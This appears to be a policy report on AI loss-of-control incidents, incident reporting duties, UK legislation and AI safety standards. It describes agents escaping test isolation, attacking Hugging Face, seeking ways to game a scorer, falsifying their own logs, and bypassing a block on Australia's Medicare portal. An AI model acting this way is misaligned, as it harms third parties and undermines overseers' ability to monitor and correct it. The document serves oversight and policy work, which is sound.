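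AISI thinks it can greatly expand tests based on past incidents, but they cover only failures that somebody has already seen. AISI calls detecting entirely new kinds of failure "an urgent and open technical question".

AISI published guidance for developers, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, on 12 October 2026. It covers the practices AISI thinks frontier companies need most urgently and how AISI will develop them with industry. In *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, Daws (2026) describes the guidance as addressing gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate their models.

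Even a perfectly realistic test needs many runs to show that a behaviour is rare. As a rule of thumb, if a model behaves well in n independent runs, testers can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that a model exceeds its authority less than once in 1,000 runs, they would need about 3,000 runs without a failure. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy is $168. At that price, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000 for one model in one setting.

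## Preparing for incidents and responding to them

No practical number of tests can rule out rare failures, so an institute also needs a plan for those its tests miss. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform and into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Neither incident was a catastrophe, but OpenAI took a week to realise what its agents had done in one case and nearly two months in the other.

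### RAND's argument

The natural starting point for a plan is RAND's July 2025 study for the UK government, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). The study divides the problem into detection, escalation and containment. It defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences".

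They argue that firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough, and that containment may fail altogether if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Early detection is therefore vital, but experts don't agree on which capabilities or warning signs to look for. Most detection depends on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody may be monitoring it. Even when someone notices a problem, there is no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response.

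In 2025 the evidence for this came mostly from research in which advanced models showed signs of deception, self-preservation and replication, and we can infer little from it about how an emergency would unfold. The incidents of 2026 are a better test, and they support the point about thresholds most strongly.

Besides calling for a shared definition and suggesting mandatory reporting, Somani and colleagues recommend that governments track computing resources. They want developers to write escalation protocols, practise them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They also want protected channels for employees who report problems. They address these recommendations to broad groups such as "government stakeholders", so each country still has to decide which official does what.

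### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. It ran the models as agents, without their usual safeguards, in environments it had tried to isolate from the internet. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
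| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, but they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have gained administrator control of an internal software server, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by a new route |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
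| 19 July | Another alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI says the activity did not affect its own customers' data.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI missed and others that it failed to act on. Better monitoring would help only with the ones it missed. On 27 June the monitoring worked, and staff understood that agents were using a server as a message board and a route through the network, but they let the run continue. On 5 July they dealt with the compromised server, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp how significant the agents' communication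 was. Agents were back on the internet about two days after the rebuilt server came online.

OpenAI discovered partly by chance that it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. Three days later it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

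Stopping the agents took longer than the attack. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, but did not stop all training and use of the main model until 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down another saved version from the same family. Meanwhile, agents running a different internal model had found key material that earlier agents had left on the server, and used it to regain administrator access. A plan that only stopped the original agents would still have let other agents regain access this way.

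OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but it is easier to build a monitor for a known attack than for one that hasn't happened yet.

### What METR found

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to spend six days at its offices studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

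Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for a way to fool the program that scored them. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the code that counted as a correct answer, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers, although they recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks. As far as METR could tell, the scorer did not check transcripts, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

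The agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR assessed contained successful falsifications, all of them small. Investigators therefore need a second set of logs that the agent cannot access.

METR's findings have limits. OpenAI set the dates that the researchers could examine and had the right to remove non-public information. METR had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, because there was so much material. METR admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. It did not examine how OpenAI had responded, so the account of the warning signs comes from OpenAI.

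Even so, OpenAI published far more detail than the law required, as Platformer points out. Another company may publish much less.

### The Medicare breach

OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked a public model's usual safeguards, to research medical spending. When Australia's Medicare portal denied it some information, the agent bypassed the block, read non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*, people described this as the first known case of an AI system breaching a government network. OpenAI and the Australian government both said there was no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

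Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The breach happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, 83 days after the breach.

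The email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and reported it to the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber and intelligence agency, the same day. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email.

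The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He was right, but his government's own reporting route added more than a week. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" and said the agent's contacts with three other public websites appeared "entirely normal". But according to the later timeline, the agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. A government should label its first account of an incident as provisional.

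### What a 24-hour reporting duty would have changed

The answer depends on what starts the clock.

| Event that starts the clock | Hugging Face report due | Medicare report due |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks in | 12 July, before OpenAI knew | 20 June, before OpenAI knew |
| Staff see an agent break a security boundary | Late May on a strict reading, 6 July on a looser one | 13 August at the latest |
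| Staff link the agent to an outside victim | 21 July | 13 August at the latest |

Reporting duties normally start when an organisation becomes aware of an incident, because a deadline counted from the break-in would pass before anyone knew there was something to report. On that basis, a 24-hour duty would have brought the Medicare warning forward by at least 28 days, during which a criminal could have found and used the same weakness. But it would not have shortened the 54 days between the breach and the latest date by which OpenAI had recorded it, because that delay was a failure of detection.

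A duty to report only harm to outsiders would have changed almost nothing for Hugging Face, because OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public the next day. A duty to report serious security failures inside OpenAI would have produced a report by 6 July, the day before the evaluations resumed and five days before the attack. That report would have helped only if its recipient had understood it and persuaded OpenAI to wait.

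With a low reporting threshold, an institute could receive more reports than it can handle, because agents often break small rules. A reasonable compromise would be to require a report within 24 hours when an agent gains access that nobody gave it or gets past a network control, and a monthly count of all less serious incidents.

### What an institute should have ready

RAND's definition is too narrow to trigger a response, because it may be too late to act once the consequences look catastrophic. Both incidents would almost certainly fall below the $1.4 billion threshold that Stix and colleagues set for loss of control. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* defines incidents as events that "did or could have caused harm", which includes near misses. An institute could limit this definition to loss of control by reusing the tests for sorting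 cases and counting only events in which a system exceeded its authority or its operator could not have stopped it in time.

**Detection criteria** should be things that a tired engineer can recognise at night, such as an agent using credentials nobody gave it, contacting other agents through an unapproved channel, or altering its logs. OpenAI is developing a similar list. The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels are harder to use for this purpose. For example, the Hugging Face attack arguably involved two of the Level 4 criteria, strategic concealment and measurable harm, but Level 4 also includes "widespread production incidents", and this was an internal test.

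The institute should take incident reports through a telephone line and an inbox that staff monitor day and night. The first question on the reporting form should be whether an AI agent caused the incident, so that nobody files the report as an ordinary software flaw. The institute should also send itself a test report in the middle of the night and time how long it takes to reach a minister's office.

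On 27 June, OpenAI's staff most needed the authority to escalate, or at least a rule for when to use it. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. An institute without legal powers can't order a company to pause, but it can put a similar rule in its access agreements, along with the name of someone at each developer who can stop a run at any hour. The institute's own duty officer should be able to alert the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and ministers without waiting for proof or for the host department's permission.

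**Containment plans.** A developer's plan should list every copy of a model and every account and credential its agents can reach. Staff should then:

1. stop the runs and cut their network access
2. preserve the logs
3. replace the credentials
4. search for anything the agents left behind
5. have someone outside the testing team approve the restart

The approval is there because OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations two days after finding that agents had taken over a server. If an essential service depends on the system, the service's operator also needs to know how to run it without the system. For example, a hospital cannot switch off its scheduling software for a week unless staff have practised scheduling without it.

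The review after an incident should cover the response as well as the agents' behaviour. An institute should agree in advance that investigators can interview the people who received the early alerts, and should check six months later whether the promised changes have happened.

Exercises can expose gaps with less harm than incidents do. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which RAND Europe developed with the AI Security Institute (AISI) and a Canadian research institute. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members facing a simulated AI crisis. This is good practice for ministers, but on-call staff had to make the most important decision on 27 June, and they need unannounced drills of their own.

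### The British response and the Bill

*UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* (Collins, 2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan wanted more action on what AI agents do without authorisation. In October 2026, ministers requested a joint plan for agent incidents. The NCSC, AISI, the culture department and the new National Agentic Security Unit are all involved, so the plan needs to name which of them should be contacted first.

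The main legislation, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, updates the security rules for essential services. It also adds 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines for reporting incidents, according to MLex's *UK businesses to face new cybersecurity duties, increased oversight in bill* (2025). UK Parliament's *Explanatory Notes* (2025) list clauses on enforcement, financial penalties and requiring information. The rules also cover incidents without an attacker, since the government's *Summary of the Bill* includes equipment failure and human error among the risks.

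The Bill newly covers data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, businesses that control large amounts of electricity demand, and designated critical suppliers to essential services, according to Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. AI developers are not on that list, but one might still come within the rules if it ran a British data centre or if a hospital depended on its model. Baroness Kidron tabled an amendment adding the words "an AI product or service" to find out whether the Bill's definition of a digital service includes AI models and agents, according to the amendment list in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Peers use such amendments to make ministers explain a text, so hers shows that the original wording left room for doubt.

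The government's own amendment on AI incidents goes further, though Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a narrower power than Smith does. As Miller reads it, ministers could gather information when an incident results from "loss of oversight or control" of an agent, and companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. When Dame Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

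If Miller is right, a British company in OpenAI's position would not have had to report what it found in late May, and perhaps not what it found on 5 July either. He works for HelmGuard, a technology vendor, and may have a commercial interest in stricter rules, but he also has relevant experience. His company's agents skipped required reviews and changed colleagues' code, and one tried to fetch secrets from live systems. These actions came 50 to 100 steps into a task, where nobody would normally look.

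Members of both Houses have proposed more:

- Lord Tarassenko tabled three amendments on statutory powers for AISI, which Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* links to the Hugging Face attack.
- Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience, an idea the government rejected.
- Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an emergency power to shut down data centres or AI systems that pose a catastrophic risk. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* says that 11 MPs supported it but the government did not.

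Sobel's proposal would require data centres to install shutdown equipment and hold regular exercises, and would let operators challenge an order in the High Court. It would be useful in an emergency that ministers knew about. It would not have helped with either 2026 incident, even if the computers had been in Britain, because nobody knew there was anything to switch off. The alert of 27 June shows that detection is also not enough without a duty to act. A government should therefore fund monitoring and decide who can stop a run before it spends heavily on shutdown equipment.

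Telecompaper reports that the government's changes would also limit international information sharing under the Bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Australia belongs to the alliance, but Singapore and Kenya, which work with AISI in the international network on AI measurement, do not. AISI should find out now what it could tell those two countries during an incident.

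### How the response differs from misuse

After a criminal attack, investigators try to identify the attacker and may keep their findings secret for a time so that the attacker doesn't learn them. Governments hope that arrests or sanctions will deter others. The attacker hides, destroys evidence and can try again with different tools.

When an agent acts on its own, investigators need to find its operator, which may not know that anything has happened. An operator that does know can help a lot, because it has the logs and can stop every copy it runs. Penalties can deter a company from ignoring alerts, although threatening the agent itself with punishment makes no sense. Penalties can also deter the company from reporting those alerts, so a law should punish concealment more heavily than the original mistake.

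Secrecy is usually less useful in a loss-of-control incident than in a criminal case, because other developers, once warned, can find the same problem in their own systems. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic checked its own agents and found comparable incidents. Responders should still withhold the details of a vulnerability until the owner of the affected system has fixed it.

Hugging Face at first saw stolen credentials and unfamiliar code, as it would have in a criminal attack. While the cause of an incident is unknown, the misuse and loss-of-control teams should ask early on whether any AI developer was running agents at the time. AISI could ask several companies within an hour. If Hugging Face had been able to ask this on 16 July, OpenAI might have made the connection sooner.

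### Whether to call the agents "rogue"

Politicians and journalists often describe agents like these as rogue. The main objection to the word is that it hides the developer's responsibility by suggesting that the company could have done nothing about the agent's behaviour. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, switched off safeguards for the test, and given many agents the same credentials. It had also accidentally set some of them impossible tasks, and its staff let a run continue after an alert. An inquiry that concentrated on the agent's character could easily overlook what OpenAI and its staff did.

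The word also suggests hostility, and there is little evidence of that. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Albanese's remark that the Medicare agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" describes its behaviour better, though it still makes the agent sound like a stubborn person.

Treating the attack as an ordinary software fault would also be misleading, because nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face and many recognised that it was outside their task. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models took actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". This is more precise than "rogue", but it focuses on the models and leaves out the decisions that gave them the opportunity.

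An institute can avoid the problem by naming the operator and the agent together. A minister who reads "An agent that OpenAI was testing without its usual safeguards broke into Hugging Face" learns who was responsible for the system, what it did and where to start asking questions.

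## Advising ministers, funding research and setting standards

An institute can explain an incident from its logs, but ministers also need advice about dangers that nobody has yet seen. On 29 November 2026 the directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI), de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote a letter about recursive self-improvement, and the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read from it in Parliament the next day.

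Until then, AISI had mostly published measurements. When its Frontier AI Trends Report came out in December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology stressed that it offered data and no policy recommendations. In the letter, the directors gave a judgement. They introduced their warning about human control with the words "we believe, though remain highly uncertain", The Straits Times reported. Without that hedge, Burnham might have thought his experts were forecasting a loss of control, when they had told him that one was possible and that they could be wrong.

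### Where the letter's evidence came from

The directors drew on three years of AISI's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations, according to a summary by the business magazine Inc. Russia (2026). The table separates AISI's measurements, the companies' figures and AISI's conclusions.

| Origin | Claim |
|---|---|
| AISI's tests | The length of cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 in under five |
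| Anthropic's figures | Its Claude models did most of the work on 26% of research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February |
| OpenAI's figures | The average researcher ran agents that did nearly six eight-hour days of work per day, up from about half a day in early 2026 |
| AISI's inference | Recursive self-improvement is much closer, and the use of AI in AI research could speed up progress substantially as early as 2027 |
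| AISI's judgement of safety techniques | They have "significant limitations", with no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems |

AISI's published measurements are only loosely connected to its inference. ITPro reports that the strongest models released since February have improved even faster on cyber tasks, but a model can get better at hacking without getting better at choosing experiments. The data that bear directly on recursive self-improvement came from the companies, and AISI acknowledged that much of it was their internal estimates. The direction of any bias is hard to guess, since a company might overstate its automation to impress investors or understate it to avoid alarming regulators.

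The judgement about safety techniques has stronger support. AISI's staff have broken the safeguards of every system they tested and watched agents act against real people. By July 2026 they had also attacked the internal monitors of frontier companies, according to a post on the AI Security Institute's blog. A German summary, HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, reports that the directors told Burnham there was no known way to fully ensure that models always act as their developers intend.

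A minister could easily mistake the 26% for a government measurement, so advisers should state beside each figure who produced it and whether anyone outside the company has checked it.

### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

Nobody has reported a case of full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has recorded no fully autonomous development of a new model. In the RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

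The companies' figures also reveal less about speed than they seem to. Suppose all research tasks take equally long and people do them one after another. If AI takes over a share f of the work and does it s times faster, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does 26% of the work (f = 0.26), research would be only 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast even if AI finished its tasks instantly. But Anthropic also reported that more than 90% of its research work involved AI substantially. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and halved the time for another 64%, research would be 1 ÷ (0.32 + 0.10), or about 2.4, times as fast. If people spent all the time they saved on checking AI's work, there would be no gain. The reported figures are compatible with all three outcomes.

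OpenAI's numbers have a similar weakness, because they measure how much work agents do and not what it achieves. A researcher who sets ten agents to work on a bad idea uses a lot of agent time and learns very little. OpenAI also estimated that, at the prices it charges customers, its researchers' use of agents in September would have cost about twice their pay excluding shares. That shows how heavily the company relies on agents, but not what the agents cost it to run.

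In the same month, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its progress due to AI. This is evidence that a runaway process had not already begun, but it is weaker evidence about 2027, because Claude had led a negligible share of tasks only six months earlier. AISI itself listed reasons why progress might slow: too little computing power, too little new training data, and AI systems' inability to interpret ambiguous results by themselves. For example, an agent can write the code for a hundred experiments overnight, but the experiments can't run until chips are available.

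Sarma and colleagues conclude that it is unclear how much AI is speeding up AI research, partly because companies do not systematically report on it. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of this research each has automated, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how many improvements began as an AI system's idea.

AISI's argument about partial automation is stronger than its forecast because it doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, a company will have to give the checking to other AI systems. A mistake those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Sarma and colleagues add that research agents already have an insider's access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, so an attacker who took over one could subtly influence the systems the company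 builds next.

Ministers have to act before the uncertainty clears, but they can choose measures they would not much regret if the forecast turned out wrong. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues apply this test to American policy. They think the evidence points to rapid progress towards automated AI research, but they are less sure that automation will greatly accelerate capabilities or cause severe harm. They therefore favour preparation, such as giving government more information about automated research and agreeing in advance on the thresholds at which it would become too dangerous. If a threshold were crossed, they would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer. They are unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm.

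### What the government did with the advice

Burnham acted quickly. He had already spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the date on the letter. By 1 December he had announced a Cabinet committee on AI, asked companies to work with AISI on new standards, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries. He also promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* statement gives four guardrails for it:

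- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

These aims are sensible, and most bear directly on loss of control. But the committee, the compact and the standards are ways of reaching decisions later, and none changes what a developer may do with an unreleased agent now. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027.

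Burnham will also need other governments to agree. In early December, few people knew what form the compact would take, according to a Politico analysis summarised by the Greek news site Enikos in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. One senior figure described the likely approach as almost a "coalition of the willing". Politico expected Burnham to begin private talks rather than make any major move when he took over the presidency from President Trump in Miami later that month.

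In September the G20's technology ministers unanimously endorsed the American "Carolina Principles", according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. These non-binding principles favour separate rules for each sector, discourage new AI regulators, and encourage governments to consider the cost of delaying useful products. G20 leaders were due to adopt them formally in December. Britain could still pursue common standards and independent checks under these principles, but the new AI regulator that a Commons committee has proposed would go against them.

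### Why advice on misuse is easier to act on

Burnham's announcement also dealt with November's cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, a problem for which he could assign specific tasks. He ordered an urgent investigation, asked the department for an expert-led review, and asked the Cabinet Secretary, who heads the civil service, to arrange a rapid check of every department's cyber defences.

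Misuse advice can also reach far beyond government. In April 2026 two ministers, Kendall and Jarvis, warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (2026), that new AI models could do work that had required rare expertise. They wanted every firm to adopt official security guidance and use the National Cyber Security Centre's services, as Quinn reported for the technology site Digit. They cited AISI's finding that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every four months. AISI's directors used the same kind of trend in November, but they had no equivalent list of services for the Prime Minister to recommend.

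AISI can also test a safeguard against misuse and report how well it works. In October 2026 it assessed open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. According to the AI Security Institute's blog, the filtering was effective and selective, but might not survive fine-tuning (further training of a published model). A minister could, for example, use that result to encourage developers to filter their data, while warning that filtering alone would not make a model safe to publish.

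Loss-of-control advice can be equally specific about present agents. An institute can tell a department to take away an agent's permission to delete records, and the department can do it the same day. Specific advice is harder to give about the much more capable systems discussed in the November letter, because nobody knows which safeguards would work. For those systems, the most useful advice is often to fund research, collect better information and agree on what developers should do in the meantime.

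### Paying outsiders for alignment research

The Alignment Project is AISI's main attempt to fill the research gap. It launched on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Its partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the British public funders UK Research and Innovation and ARIA, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, and the companies Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.

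The project offers grants of up to £1 million, Amazon cloud computing credits worth up to £5 million, and private investment for companies that develop alignment methods. The credits matter because many academics can't afford to run experiments on large models. The project also invites applicants from outside computer science, including cognitive scientists.

In February 2026, AISI announced a first group of 60 projects and said that new partners had brought total funding to £27 million. That would average £450,000 per project if it all went to those 60, but some may be for later rounds. By 26 October, AISI had published no findings from the projects on its blog. Eight months is a short time for basic research, so this doesn't mean the work has failed, but ministers shouldn't yet count the programme as a working safeguard.

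An institute has good reasons to pay outside researchers. They don't need security clearance to study open-weight models, they can stay in universities instead of joining the civil service, and they may try ideas that the institute's staff would dismiss. Their work can also inform advice directly. In 2024 AISI paid the research organisation Epoch AI to interview AI researchers about the automation of their work and how to measure it, two years before the subject reached the Prime Minister.

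A developer could gain influence over research into whether its own systems are controllable. Anthropic is a partner in the project, and the project's advisory board included a Google DeepMind scientist at launch. Their knowledge is valuable, and the board also had independent academics, but nobody from a company should help decide on a proposal to test that company's models. Another risk is that outside researchers may choose problems that produce good papers but don't help anyone supervise an agent. AISI could reduce this risk by asking each research team which safety technique its work would improve and how a developer could use the result.

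### What a standard could require

The AI Security Institute (AISI) planned to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks of the November letter, for discussion before the Miami summit. Inc. Russia reports that the standards would cover monitoring of frontier models, transparency about automated research, and risk management. In October guidance, AISI had said it wanted to help establish good practice that could later inform formal technical standards, rather than impose requirements.

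A standard is useful only if someone can tell whether a company has met it. The last column below gives illustrative requirements, not AISI's wording.

| Subject | Too vague to check | Possible to check |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The company monitors its agents | Outsiders stage 50 harmful actions twice a year, and the company reports how many its monitor missed |
| Automated research | The company is open about its use of AI | Every three months, the company tells AISI what share of research tasks AI led and how much computing power AI-directed experiments used |
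| Risk management | The company takes risks seriously | The company names in advance the result that would make it pause, and the person who would decide |

The American practices of 16 October 2026 are the most detailed government example so far. NIST's AI center wrote them with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, for organisations that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) describes the ten voluntary practices, which cover preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. Developers should assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their controls.

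Many of the practices are specific enough to check. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists several. A developer should let an agent reach only the network addresses on an approved list, and plant "canaries", which are markers that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't. The developer should also have a policy for shutting agents down if the monitoring fails. Before restarting the agents, it should confirm that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work. If OpenAI had followed this last practice, it would have had to do much more before it resumed its cyber evaluations in July.

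The agencies also defined a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. An agent that obeys an attacker's planted instructions doesn't count, because somebody instructed it. This keeps loss of control separate from misuse, but investigators may not know for days whether an attacker was involved, and a company could put off reporting until they do. The definition also leaves out passive loss of control.

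### The international network and other forums

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that these institutes are well placed to help write common standards because they have technical staff, an international remit and government standing, and can bring a country's AI experts together. The paper considers three possible groups: the countries that signed a declaration at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul; the United States and China with some of those countries; and a group open to the whole world.

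The ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which AISI co-ordinates, is closest to the Seoul group. The network met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on good practice in testing. This work matters because if one institute gave a model ten times as much computing power as another did, their governments could reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

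The network can give standards a common method of measurement, but it can't make developers follow them. Institutes also have more experience of joint testing for misuse than for loss of control. An international exercise on agents in July 2025 covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. A similar exercise on whether agents exceed their authority would be a good next step, particularly for members without early access to models, who could run it on open-weight ones.

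Other groups are writing their own commitments. In November 2026 Canada, France, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands joined ten companies in signing the "Paris call for AI safety and security", according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies, which included OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

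The United States and China have instead set up their own dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article, points out that they have no shared definition of such an incident, so nobody knows when to use the channel. A common definition would probably be the easiest to agree on of everything these groups have discussed. The American wording on control incidents would be a reasonable first draft, and AISI's network could test it on the incidents of 2026.

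A compact that limited development would need much more than shared definitions, because each country would want proof that the others were complying. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has suggested that the country could use its background in semiconductor design to develop ways of verifying what AI systems do, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Fist and colleagues also want to fund verification technology for this purpose. The technology would be worth developing even if the Manchester talks failed.

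### Whether voluntary standards are enough

Voluntary promises have a mixed record. DSIT's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* describes how the UK government asked companies in October 2023 to decide in advance which risks they would monitor and at what level of danger they would slow down or pause. Sixteen companies promised to publish such policies at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025 only 12 companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

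AISI told the Prime Minister that developers decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and that outsiders often can't check whether they keep to their own limits. After the Hugging Face attack, a UK parliamentary committee wrote to ministers to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. A careful company is also at a disadvantage when a rival ignores the standard.

Developers are writing standards too. OpenAI proposed its own in September 2026, according to *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks* (Curi, 2026). Companies know their systems best, so governments should listen to them. But the American campaign group ARI is right to insist, in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, that developers alone should not set safety standards. A company would naturally prefer requirements it already meets.

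There is still a good case for starting with voluntary standards. The techniques are changing quickly, and a law that required a particular monitor might keep it in use after agents had learned to evade it. Legislation is also slow. Ministers introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in 2025, and Parliament had still not passed it in early December 2026. American companies can follow a British standard without raising questions of jurisdiction, and their government is less likely to object to it than to a British law.

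Some people in the industry would go no further. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, told reporters at the G20 technology meeting that governments should regulate "practical and actual harm", not hypothetical harm, and that companies should be responsible for safety. Since the 2026 incidents, that distinction is a weaker argument for inaction. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, took the opposite view in ITPro and wanted transparency to be a condition of operating in the UK.

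A government has options between a voluntary standard and a statutory one. RAND has described several models for AI security, including an industry body that certifies companies and a government programme that authorises developers to supply federal agencies. The UK could adapt the second by buying AI only from developers that meet AISI's standards and let outsiders check that they do. This would need no new regulator and would give companies a commercial reason to comply, although a developer that does little business with the British government could accept losing its contracts.

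Voluntary standards would also be more effective if AISI published a list each year of which developers had met each requirement, which had refused, and which had not allowed a check. AISI would have to keep some details confidential. A company might also respond by withdrawing co-operation, so ministers or an outside auditor should publish the list if doing so would otherwise reduce AISI's access. When ministers publish the standards, they should set a date for the first list and say which requirements they would make compulsory if a major developer still had not met them.
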